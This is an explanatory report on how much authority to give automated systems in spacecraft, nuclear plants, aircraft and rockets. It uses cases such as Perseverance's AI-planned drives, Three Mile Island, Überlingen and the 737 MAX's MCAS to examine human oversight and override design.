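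The third function is new. Perseverance estimates how far it has moved by comparing pictures taken every metre or so, and small errors add up. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) explains that the estimate can be wrong by up to 35 metres after a long drive. The rover may then calculate that it is too near dangerous ground, stop early and wait for people to match its panorama to orbital images, which can take a day or more.

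With Mars Global Localization, the rover does the matching itself in about two minutes and finds its position to within 25 centimetres. It first did this in regular operations on 2 February 2026, and again on 16 February. The engineers had tested the method on data from 264 earlier stops, and it found the right position every time. The tests used real Martian scenery, so they are good evidence that the method works on similar ground, but if none of the stops were on featureless terrain, they don't measure how it would perform there.

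The calculation runs on a commercial processor that the rover originally carried to communicate with a small helicopter. The processor, of a type used in mid-2010s smartphones, is more than 100 times faster than the rover's main computers but less protected against radiation. The engineers therefore have it repeat the calculation, and a main computer accepts the answer only if the results match. During testing, the calculated position was repeatedly wrong by one millimetre, which the engineers traced to about 25 damaged bits in a gigabyte of memory. Repetition is good at catching temporary errors, but permanent damage could affect every run in the same way, so the software now isolates the damaged bits while it calculates.

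JPL expects that engineers will be able to command the rover to drive "potentially unlimited distances" without contacting Earth. Uncertainty about its position was the main limit on how far it could drive alone, but people still choose the destination, and scientists will want to stop at interesting outcrops. On a longer drive, each human approval also covers more ground, much of which nobody has seen from the surface.

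Unlike the landing, this delegation was never strictly necessary. JPL handed over the decision to save time.

### Drives planned by a generative model

In December 2025, JPL also tried giving some of the planning on Earth to software. Human planners usually mark out a route as a series of *waypoints*, no more than about 100 metres apart, where the rover takes up new instructions. For two drives, engineers used Claude to propose the waypoints. Claude is a generative AI model from the American company Anthropic that can interpret images as well as text.

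The model did not run on the rover. According to NASA, it received the same kinds of images and data that human planners use. It then identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples in pictures from orbit and produced a continuous path, NASA says. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that engineers first gave the model material from their years of driving. The model built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised its own drafts and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

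The engineers then ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including its predicted positions. They reviewed the route themselves and made small changes before sending it to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

NASA's description of the route as planned "without the input of human route planners" is a little too strong. Anthropic reports that in one narrow corridor the human drivers divided the route more finely than the model had, because ground-level pictures that the model hadn't seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. This extra evidence made their review more useful than a second opinion on the same images.

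Two successful drives show that the method can work, but they can't establish how often the model would propose a dangerous route. Neither NASA nor Anthropic reports how many drafts the engineers rejected or how a human-planned route over the same ground would have compared. Anthropic, which makes the model, also says the engineers estimate that it will halve planning time.

The rover made some decisions itself once it set off. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* reconstructs the second drive. Planners use the reconstruction to see why the rover chose one path over the alternatives, and they can then change the limits for the next drive.

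On 10 December, the rover was under two kinds of oversight. People were in the loop for the route, which they had to approve before it took effect, but out of the loop for the steering, which they had authorised in advance. Distance alone can't explain the difference, because Mars was about 360 million kilometres away in both cases. The engineers had a day to examine a route while the rover sat still, but if the rover had needed approval at every rock, it would have spent most of its time waiting for replies.

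UNOOSA's rule would have put people on the loop for the entire drive, which is weaker oversight than JPL used for the route. Starlink satellites, though only a few hundred kilometres above Earth, make their avoidance burns with less human review than Perseverance's planned routes get on Mars.

### A satellite that can't receive commands

AstroForge, an American company that wants to mine asteroids, plans to launch a satellite with no receiver for commands. The satellite, Autonomy-1, will send telemetry to Earth but is meant to complete its mission "without a single command from the ground" after separating from the rocket (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). It will fly in Earth orbit, where distance would hardly delay a command.

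AstroForge plans to fly its autonomous control system, Solo, first in shadow mode, without control of the spacecraft, on an asteroid mission called DeepSpace-2. The mission had not launched by November 2026. In June, AstroForge's Matt Gialich wrote in *We Built the Spacecraft* that the company was preparing for a launch in the fourth quarter, but a company page is now titled *DeepSpace-2 Launching 2027*. The spacecraft is due to share a rocket with IM-3, a lunar lander from Intuitive Machines. Intuitive Machines is aiming for March or April 2027, according to Zacks Equity Research's *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook*.

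That leaves little time to learn from the first flight before the second. AstroForge's *DeepSpace-2* puts the arrival at the asteroid a year after launch, so the spacecraft would now arrive in the spring of 2028 at the earliest. If Autonomy-1 flies in 2027 as planned, AstroForge will by then have at most several months of shadow-mode results from the cruise and none from the approach to the asteroid.

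Shadow mode also doesn't test how Solo would handle the consequences of its own decisions. If Solo would have fired a thruster for 40 seconds and the controllers fire it for 30, engineers can compare the two decisions, but the spacecraft continues on the controllers' path. Solo never has to correct for the extra ten seconds, or for the errors that might build up over a hundred such decisions.

There are serious reasons to want a spacecraft that nobody can command. Without a receiver, it is immune to faulty commands from its operators and false ones from attackers. Faulty commands have ended missions. In 1988, Soviet controllers sent the Phobos 1 probe a faulty sequence that switched off the thrusters that kept it facing the Sun, and its batteries ran down. In 1982, a faulty command from Earth left the Viking 1 lander unable to point its antenna at Earth, and NASA never heard from it again.

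AstroForge has also had trouble with communication, and lost its Odin spacecraft after launching it in 2025. A spacecraft that depends on instructions from Earth can do little once it stops receiving them. Removing the receiver would also make the demonstration convincing, because sceptics couldn't suspect engineers of secretly helping.

A spacecraft that can manage alone can still carry a receiver, as Voyager 2 did. If AstroForge wanted to prove that nobody had intervened, it could fit a receiver, leave it unused and have the satellite report every command it received. It could prevent most attacks by using encryption and having the satellite accept only a few commands, such as an order to stop manoeuvring. The benefits that require removing the receiver are therefore small.

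Relying only on decisions authorised in advance could be a serious disadvantage, because people are most useful when something happens that no engineer anticipated. Deep Space 1 lost its star tracker, the camera it used to tell which way it was pointing, six months after the Remote Agent experiment. Engineers spent months writing software that let its science camera do part of the star tracker's job, uploaded it, and guided the probe past a comet in 2001. They could not have authorised that software in advance, because nobody had thought of it.

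According to Payload's *AstroForge Provides an Update on its Brokkr-1 Demo Mission*, AstroForge needed 20 days and the help of other companies to get a signal from its first satellite, Brokkr-1, after its launch in April 2023. A magnetic field from the satellite's refining equipment then disturbed its orientation, and its solar panels didn't open until 2 September. AstroForge had known about the magnetic field before launch and flown anyway. If Brokkr-1 had carried no receiver, its software would have had to handle all of these problems, including any that the company had underestimated.

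AstroForge takes a more moderate approach with its deep-space platform. It advertises more than a week of operation without ground contact, and offers software updates by radio. That combination seems better suited to a distant mission than Autonomy-1's design, because the spacecraft can keep operating when contact is lost or an antenna is busy, and people can use the updates to correct their mistakes.

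In Earth orbit, the missing receiver would also be a problem for nearby satellites. Plover gets its warnings of approaching debris from the ground. Autonomy-1 has no command link to receive them, so it would need another source of tracking data, or would have to keep to a predictable path and let other operators avoid it. If it did manoeuvre and its software developed a fault, AstroForge could watch the telemetry and warn the other operators but couldn't stop the next burn. Only an expiry date or a propellant limit set before launch could end its permission to manoeuvre.

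## How do nuclear and chemical plants shut down without waiting for approval?

Autonomy-1's safety will depend on limits that people set before launch. Brookings sees a precedent for authorising decisions in advance in the automatic safety systems of nuclear power plants. Nuclear engineers have decades of experience with machines that act before people can, but how much of it applies to spacecraft depends on how those machines work and who controls their settings.

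### How a reactor trips

A *reactor trip* is a rapid shutdown of the chain reaction. Operators can start one by hand, and the plant's protection system can start one automatically. The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains automatic trips for a common American design. One trigger is excessive pressure in the reactor's cooling water.

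1. Four sensors measure the pressure. Each belongs to a separate channel with its own wiring and power supply.
2. An electronic switch in each channel compares the reading with a fixed *setpoint*, 2,385 pounds per square inch (about 164 bar). If the reading reaches the setpoint, the switch turns its output off.
3. Two independent logic circuits each count how many of the four channels have switched off. At two, each circuit cuts the current to a coil that was holding a circuit breaker closed.
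4. The two breakers sit one after the other on the line that powers the control-rod drives. When either opens, the drives lose power and release the rods.
5. The rods, which absorb neutrons, fall into the core and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds.

This is the simplest kind of fixed-rule automation. The older version of the design uses about 750 relays. Most steps remove power, so a power failure, which the NRC considers the most likely fault, normally shuts the reactor down instead of disabling its protection.

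The two-out-of-four vote guards against both missed trips and false ones. Suppose the channels err independently, and each has a 1 per cent chance of missing a real rise in pressure. The trip is blocked only if at least three channels miss it, and the chance of that is about 4 in a million. If each channel also has a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, a system that needed only one vote would trip the reactor falsely about 4 per cent of the time. Requiring two votes reduces this to about 0.06 per cent.

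Voting also lets technicians test a channel while the reactor runs. They set that channel to "tripped", and a trip signal from any one of the other three will then shut the reactor down.

Once a protective action has begun, it runs to completion. If the pressure falls below the setpoint while the rods are dropping, they keep dropping. The engineering standard IEEE 279, as quoted in the Federal Register (1997), includes completion in the protective function. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* calls for the same when an operator starts the action by hand. Under a later standard, IEEE 603, an operator must act deliberately to return the system to normal. *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action* (Heil, 1986) reports that some engineers asked whether this requirement ruled out letting a system end its own operation, and that the standard's drafters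 clarified the text.

### Who approves the setpoints

American law distinguishes between a *safety limit*, which protects the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and the setting at which automatic protection starts. The federal regulation *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* requires a setting that lets the automatic action correct the problem before the reactor exceeds the limit. In the Westinghouse design, the pressure limit is typically 2,735 pounds per square inch, 350 above that setting, to allow for instrument errors and the time the control rods take to fall.

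The company that wants to run the reactor derives these figures from its safety analysis and proposes them to the NRC, which can add its own. The figures then become part of the operating licence. One plant's specification, the NRC's *Safety Limits and Limiting Safety System Settings*, also governs when plant staff may bypass a channel. According to the NRC's *Criteria for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems*, federal regulations incorporate IEEE 279 and the 1991 edition of IEEE 603, so these standards have legal force too.

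Under the eCFR, a company may change many things at its plant without asking, but not if the change alters the technical specifications. Such a change needs a licence amendment, and the steps listed by the NRC include notice for public comment and consultation with the state. Changing even a single setpoint can require an application. The NRC's *Forwards license amend request 92-09 to licenses DPR-80 & DPR-82* (2017) is an archive entry for an application concerning a temperature-related trip.

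If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, its operators must shut it down, and they can't restart it until the NRC authorises them to. A spacecraft usually needs human approval to leave safe mode too. Its operators can change its thresholds themselves, as SpaceX has done, but a reactor's operators can't change its protection settings that way, even if they are sure the new settings are better.

### Half an hour for the operators

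Engineers also have to decide which actions they can leave to people in the control room. In Germany, which closed its last nuclear power plants in 2023, designers had to show that for the first 30 minutes, automatic systems could control the accidents considered in the design without any action by the operators. British inspectors expect protection to start automatically against faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes.

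This criterion sets a minimum value for human time in the inequality for human approval. Designers cannot assume that a well-trained crew will understand an alarm in four minutes, even if crews often do so in exercises. Operators may still act sooner, because the criterion restricts only what designers may assume.

ECSS uses the same approach when it rules out spacecraft that need a response from the ground within a set number of hours. With a 30-minute minimum for human response, a docking abort with a 20-second deadline would have to be automatic, even if an engineer is watching and ready to act. An avoidance burn with eight hours' notice could wait for approval if a contact window opens in time. The rule would not need to specify whether the spacecraft is near Earth or in deep space.

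### How often may a shutdown system fail?

Chemical plants, refineries and fuel depots also use automatic shutdowns. For example, when a sensor detects that a tank is nearly full, a logic unit closes the inlet valve. Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC 61508 for industry in general and IEC 61511 for process plants, grade such functions by *safety integrity level*. For a function that must act no more than about once a year, the level corresponds to the function's average chance of failing when needed.

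| Level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The hardest failures to manage are those that nobody notices. If the tank's valve seizes in the open position, the plant runs normally until the day the valve has to close. Suppose a single channel, from sensor to valve, has one such failure per million hours on average, and technicians test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. A failure can happen at any time between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. Then

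average probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻³.

That is about 1 in 230, within the range of level 2. If the tank would otherwise overflow once in ten years, it will now overflow about once in 2,300 years. Testing every month instead would reduce the probability to about 1 in 2,700, within the range of level 3.

The calculation assumes that the test finds the fault and that technicians leave the equipment working. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, a tank's gauge stuck. Staff had unknowingly left the separate high-level switch in a position where it couldn't work, so the pumps kept running until petrol overflowed and exploded.

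Adding a second channel helps less when the same fault can disable both. If either of two independent channels could close the inlet, the probability of failure would fall to about 1 in 39,000. But if 5 per cent of failures disable both channels, because of the same faulty part or maintenance mistake, it would fall only to about 1 in 4,100. These shared failures would then account for nine-tenths of the remaining risk.

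A low calculated probability of failure isn't enough to qualify a system for a safety integrity level. The calculation covers random hardware failures, whereas a programming mistake produces the same wrong response whenever the same conditions arise. The standards therefore also set requirements for the design and for how engineers develop and check the software.

### Overrides at Three Mile Island and Salem

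Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of the second reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, as designed. A relief valve had opened to reduce the pressure but then stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant that the valve had closed.

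After about two minutes, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which forced water into the reactor. Within a few more minutes, the operators had switched off one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the rest. They had seen the water level rise in the *pressuriser*, the tank that regulates the pressure, and had been trained not to let it fill up because they would then lose control of the pressure. But the level was misleading, since the reactor was losing water while the pressuriser filled. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve to stop the leak, and about half the core melted.

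The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident concluded that it would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The automatic system had correctly started the cooling using a simple rule about pressure, and the operators overrode it using more information, some of it misleading. Operators at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had made the same mistake eighteen months earlier without serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged it to warn other plants, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

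The completion rule and a 30-minute criterion wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, because both allow a deliberate human action after the automatic one. Locking the operators out would have saved the core, but in other accidents they need to stop the pumps. Plants instead adopted stricter conditions for stopping them, chiefly that the water in the reactor be well below its boiling point. The NRC also ran its own simulations to check the analyses behind the manufacturers' emergency procedures.

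Four years later, operators twice had to shut down a reactor by hand when its automatic system failed. The NRC's *Issue 75* records that the first reactor at Salem, in New Jersey, failed to trip automatically on 22 and 25 February 1983. Both breakers received the signal but neither opened, because poor maintenance had worn the devices that release them. The system's four sensors and two logic circuits could not prevent the failure, since both breakers had the same defect.

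The manual switch worked because it also powered a second coil, which could force the breakers open. The automatic signal didn't use that coil at the time, but it does now, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)*. The operators at Salem were useful partly because they had a different way to open the breakers, which engineers could also give to the automatic system.

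The two cases support making protective actions easy for people to start and harder to stop. Plover's authorisation lacks this distinction. One command from the ground cancels any burn, and cancelling halfway through leaves the satellite on a path that nobody has checked for other objects. The engineer should stop the burn at once if a thruster has stuck open, but if she only doubts that the burn was necessary, it may be safer to let it finish.

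### What nuclear regulators say about AI

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a joint view of software that learns from data. The paper explicitly sets no requirements and gives no guidance, but one of its footnotes weakens the Brookings comparison. The footnote separates rule-following automation from autonomy, much as Frakes and colleagues do, and gives the reactor protection system as an example of automation.

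They sort uses of AI by how much a failure would matter and how independently the AI acts. In the most demanding category, a failure would have serious consequences and a person has too little time to check the output. Their examples include AI-optimised protection algorithms. For these uses, either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must contain its failures.

The difficulty is proving that the AI will work properly. The nuclear regulators CNSC, ONR and NRC state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system, so an engineer has no failure rate for a neural network to use in the tank calculation. The regulators also doubt that testing alone could give significant assurance for most AI systems, because complex software has too many possible internal states. They add that reactor operators can memorise a conventional logic circuit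 and notice when it malfunctions, but can't do this with a neural network.

The regulators advise using the simplest technology that will do the job and placing conventional limits on what the AI can output. If every output within the limits is safe, an unexpected failure may do no harm. A run-time monitor applies this idea to a spacecraft. The regulators accept that AI may be worthwhile where a failure is tolerable, for instance if the AI spares workers from handling hazardous material in a glove box.

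AI can also affect safety without controlling a safety system. In one of their examples, an AI recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then shuts down more often, which trips the reactor more often and puts unnecessary demands on its protection system. Similarly, a satellite's imaging software could repeatedly drain the battery and trigger safe mode.

In December 2024, the three regulators were considering a second joint paper, according to a briefing hosted by the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS, 2024). The NRC's web page on its outside work on AI still features the first. In that first paper, published in 2024, the regulators thought it unlikely that the nuclear industry would agree on AI-specific standards in the near future.

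### How far the comparison holds

A nuclear reactor has a control system, which keeps it running from minute to minute, and a separate protection system, which shuts it down if control fails. The control system may use readings from the protection system's sensors, but the NRC's manual describes one-way devices that prevent a fault in the control system from affecting the protection system. A neural network that steers a satellite is comparable to the control system, so Brookings compares AI with the wrong part of the plant. The nuclear precedent supports letting the network act without approval if a simple, independent monitor can stop it.

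InnoCube's Safety Cage was roughly such a monitor. Astrobee's backup was less independent, because it shared the network's position estimate.

The precedent also supports fixing limits in advance and making them hard to change. For spacecraft, someone other than the operator would have to approve changes to important thresholds. Approval would have to be quick enough to let the operator correct a dangerous setting, since a satellite can't simply shut down while it waits.

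A reactor also has the advantage that dropping the control rods is almost always the right response. After the rods drop, radioactive decay in the fuel still produces heat, initially about 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full power, which is why Three Mile Island needed cooling after it shut down. A docking spacecraft or a lander may have no single action that is safe at every moment. The comparison with a reactor therefore fits a switch that cuts power to a short-circuited chip much better than it fits a descent to Mars.

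A reactor can also shut down automatically without a check on what a neighbouring plant is about to do. With satellites, a limit that is safe for one may not be safe when two manoeuvre at the same time to avoid a collision.

Technicians can inspect a reactor's protection system and replace worn parts. They generally test one of its two trains in full every 18 months, with the plant shut down. Nobody can inspect or replace parts on a probe on its way to Neptune. If the channel in the tank example went ten years without a test, its average probability of failure would rise from 1 in 230 to about 1 in 23. Controllers can test some equipment by radio, but not a valve opened or closed by an explosive charge, because it works only once.

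Reactor trips are also rare, and a plant has time to investigate each one. If Starlink's software failed as often as the channel tested yearly, it would miss about 900 of its 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in six months. Most of those encounters would pass harmlessly because SpaceX's threshold is strict, but reliability that is good for a shutdown used once in ten years could be poor for a function that each satellite uses every week or two.

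## What do aircraft and rockets show about automatic systems that override people?

Unlike a reactor, an aircraft in flight can't shut down and wait. Its automatic systems, like a spacecraft's, have to act while the vehicle is moving, sometimes when the pilot is trying to do the opposite. Airliners carry equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Some fighters have software that pulls them out of a dive. The MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX could push the nose down against the pilots' wishes. Many rockets carry equipment that destroys them if they stray off course.

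| System | Trigger | Authority | What a person can do | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner collision avoidance (TCAS II) | A possible collision is seconds away | Tells the pilots how to move vertically; they fly the manoeuvre | Refuse, if obeying would endanger the aircraft | Flight recorders and radio reports to the ground |
| Ground-collision avoidance in fighters (Auto GCAS) | The aircraft has almost reached the last point at which it could pull up | Rolls upright and pulls up | Override it | Flight data |
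| MCAS, as first sold | One sensor indicates that the nose is too high | Pushes the nose down, repeatedly | Counter it or cut the motor's power, without having been told that MCAS exists | Flight recorders, but no light in the cockpit |
| Autonomous flight termination | The rocket crosses a limit set before launch | Ends the flight, usually by destroying the rocket | Set the limits beforehand; usually nothing after lift-off | Telemetry, and a report to the regulator after a failure |

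### Two aircraft that agree in a second

TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, works independently of air traffic control. It questions the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and uses their replies to track distance and altitude. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration or FAA, explains in its booklet on the system that the main trigger is a time:

time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed.

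Two airliners 15 kilometres apart and closing at 430 metres per second are about 35 seconds from their closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, the collision-avoidance system TCAS issues a *resolution advisory* at this point, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". The designers assume that the pilot will start the manoeuvre within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, which moves the aircraft about 215 metres up or down by the closest approach. If the pilot spent another fifteen seconds consulting a controller, the aircraft would move only about 100 metres.

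Two aircraft avoiding a collision must not both climb. Whichever detects the threat first chooses a direction and sends the other a message restricting it to the opposite one, repeated every second. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses. The address is an identification number unrelated to which manoeuvre is better, but both computers have it, so they don't need to negotiate. Satellite operators have no equally universal tie-break.

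The FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS would cut near collisions by more than 90%, but would also cause a few that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The benefit depends on pilots responding as the designers expect.

### Two orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, used recordings to reconstruct the last minute in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

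| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both begin to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
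| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

In the Tupolev's cockpit, the copilot pointed out that TCAS had issued an instruction to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and all 71 people aboard the two aircraft died in the collision that followed.

The controller had worse information than TCAS. He was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision warning on his radar, and he didn't know. His main telephone line was out of service and the backup was faulty, so controllers in Karlsruhe, who had seen the danger, couldn't reach him in eleven attempts. When he repeated his instruction, he told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right, but it was on their left.

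The rules did not clearly forbid the crew's choice. One text from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, required pilots to avoid manoeuvring against an advisory. Another stated that nothing in its procedures should prevent pilots from using their best judgement and full authority. BFU called the regulations incomplete and partly contradictory.

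The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. They would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the same source. TCAS had sent them in opposite directions. The controller had left the Boeing level, and since the collision happened at 34,890 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

In October 2002, BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever a controller tells them. This is now the rule in Europe and Britain. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow the advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would jeopardise the aircraft. In the United States, FAA forbids controllers to contradict an advisory once a crew has reported it. A pilot advised to climb can still decline, but must not descend instead,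 because the other crew is relying on her not to.

Engineers changed the software as well. TCAS could already reverse an advisory, but reversals worked poorly when one crew disobeyed and both aircraft moved in the same direction. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), a revision proposed in 2004 addressed that weakness. The new standard came out in June 2008, six years after the accident.

Some pilots still follow the controller instead of the automatic system. Learmount describes a later incident in which the pilot of a Boeing 767 disregarded the system's instruction to descend and climbed as the controller had instructed, while an Airbus climbed on the advice of its own system. The aircraft missed each other by about 120 metres vertically and half a kilometre horizontally. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls a timely crew response the most important single factor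 in how well the system performs.

### Rules that a computer worked out

Engineers wrote the logic of TCAS by hand and adjusted it after tests and accidents. For its successor, ACAS X, they wrote a statistical model of how aircraft and pilots move, and put a cost on each outcome they wanted to avoid. A near collision costs a great deal, an alert a little, and reversing an earlier instruction somewhat more. A computer then works backwards from the closest approach and calculates, for each combination of positions and speeds,

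expected cost of an advisory = its immediate cost + the average cost of the best choices afterwards.

Suppose a collision counts as 10,000 units of harm and an alert counts as 1. If an alert would cut the chance of a collision from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50,000, the expected harm is 2 units without it and 1.2 with it, so the system should alert. If the alert would instead cut the chance from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200,000, the expected harm is 0.5 units without it and 1.05 with it, so the system should wait.

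The results go into a large table, and in flight the computer looks up its current situation about once a second. ACAS X is therefore neither quite fixed-rule automation nor a learned component, since it doesn't learn from experience but no engineer wrote its response to each situation. Although anyone can read a single entry, there are too many to sensibly review them all, so whoever approves such a system has to judge the model and the costs, and test the table in simulated encounters. A satellite operator could compute an avoidance policy in the same way if it had a good enough model of how other satellites behave.

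ICAO adopted standards for ACAS X in March 2022, and they became applicable that November. Pilots still fly the manoeuvre, and the rule about whose instruction prevails stays the same.

### Pulling up at the last moment

A fighter pilot can fly into the ground because of distraction, disorientation or a blackout during a hard turn. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point where it can recover, the software rolls it upright and pulls up. The pilot doesn't have to act but can override the system, according to Defence Blog.

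The designers ranked their requirements from most to least important: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last even though it is the purpose of the system. If the software can't confirm that its data are reliable, it should not intervene, even though some pilots will go unprotected. A needless pull-up could itself cause a crash, for instance into another aircraft in the formation, and pilots who had experienced a few would switch the system off.

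The software acts so late because of the second requirement. Suppose a fighter is diving at 200 metres per second at an angle of 30 degrees, losing 100 metres of height every second. If it takes a second to roll upright and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity, it loses about 235 metres. If the software had to warn the pilot and allow five seconds for a reply, it would have to start about 735 metres above the ground. Fighter pilots often fly lower than that on purpose, so they would get constant warnings. Waiting until about 235 metres, plus a margin, lets them fly low. A pilot who still hasn't pulled up by then is very likely in trouble, so the pilot's inaction helps the software tell a deliberate dive from an accidental one.

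Fighter Sweep describes a student pilot who lost control of an F-16 at about 17,000 feet. The aircraft's software began the recovery at 8,760 feet, at a speed of 652 knots. The event took just under 30 seconds, less than many pilots need to recover from a blackout.

Air Combat Command, which equips and trains American fighter units, reports that tests completed in 2010 included 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If those pull-ups were representative and independent, the true failure rate is probably below about 1 in 560. The tests are good evidence that the manoeuvre works, but weaker evidence about rare faults in the system's maps or sensors.

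The latest count, on the Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, one more of each than the laboratory reported earlier. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of the fatal accidents in which an F-16 pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The count of saves can't confirm that estimate, because it leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent. It also leaves out the times the system pulled up needlessly.

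### MCAS and the 737 MAX

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because the 737 MAX tended to raise its nose in some conditions. A small vane on each side of the fuselage measured the angle at which air met the aircraft, but MCAS used only one vane at a time. If that vane indicated too steep an angle while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS turned the horizontal part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, over about nine seconds, to push the nose down.

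The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on their control columns. But if the vane was faulty and kept giving the same reading, MCAS repeated the movement five seconds after they released the switches. The engineers had limited the size of each movement but not the total. Plover's authorisation avoids that mistake by limiting both the length of each burn and the number of burns in a week.

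Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. The transport committee of the US House of Representatives blamed poor technical assumptions at Boeing, a lack of openness by its managers and weak oversight by the FAA, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Roll Call (2020) reports that the vice president who approved the design of MCAS didn't know that it relied on a single sensor or that it would activate repeatedly.

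The pilots knew even less about MCAS. The House Transportation Committee accused Boeing of "concealing the very existence of MCAS" from them, as quoted in KSL's *US House report*. The committee's *Final Committee Report* adds that Boeing removed references to the system and rejected the idea of an indicator light.

Pilots could override MCAS with a pair of switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail. The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, used these switches and landed safely. The next crew countered MCAS more than twenty times without finding the cause. In Ethiopia, the crew cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

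Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. That might be enough time to recognise a familiar fault, but these crews faced several contradictory warnings from a system they had never heard of. Pilots can't have the half hour that operators were allowed at German nuclear plants, so aircraft designers have to keep any wrong automatic action mild enough to survive until the pilots understand it.

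The revised MCAS compares the readings from both vanes and does nothing if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once for each event, and never so hard that pilots can't hold it up with the control column.

### Rockets that end their own flight

For most of the space age, an officer on the ground decided whether to destroy a rocket that went off course. This *range safety officer* watched the rocket's position on radar, compared it with lines drawn on a map and, if necessary, sent a coded radio command that set off explosives on board.

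An autonomous system moves that decision onto the rocket. Before launch, engineers load limits on the rocket's position and speed at each stage of the flight, and rules for events such as losing navigation data. During the flight, the system gets the rocket's position and velocity from its own satellite navigation and motion sensors. Several times a second, it calculates where the rocket would fall if its engines stopped and compares that point with the limits. If the rocket breaks a rule, the system ends the flight without human approval.

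Acting sooner also allows wider limits. Suppose the predicted impact point is moving towards a town at 2 kilometres per second. If the officer and the radio link take three seconds to act, the limit has to be at least 6 kilometres short of the town. If an onboard computer takes half a second, the limit can be 1 kilometre short, so the computer is less likely to destroy a rocket that would have corrected itself.

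American launch regulations provide spaceflight's clearest legal precedent for letting a machine make a destructive decision. Part 450 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines a *flight safety system* as whatever carries out the decision to end a flight. A human can be part of the system but doesn't have to be. The regulations also don't always require such a system. FAA (2024) lists three ways a company can protect the public against a catastrophic failure: use flight abort, show that the consequences would be small enough without it, or show that the vehicle is reliable enough.

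The FAA measures the consequences of a failure by the *conditional expected casualties*, the average number of people the failure would kill or seriously injure if it happened. If that number is below 1 in 1,000, a company needs no flight safety system. If it is above 1 in 100, the onboard part of that system must have a design reliability of 99.9 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Testing alone could hardly prove this, because it would take about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure, so the rules also govern how engineers design and test each component. The requirements are lighter between the two thresholds, and the FAA (2025) published draft guidance on meeting them in May 2025.

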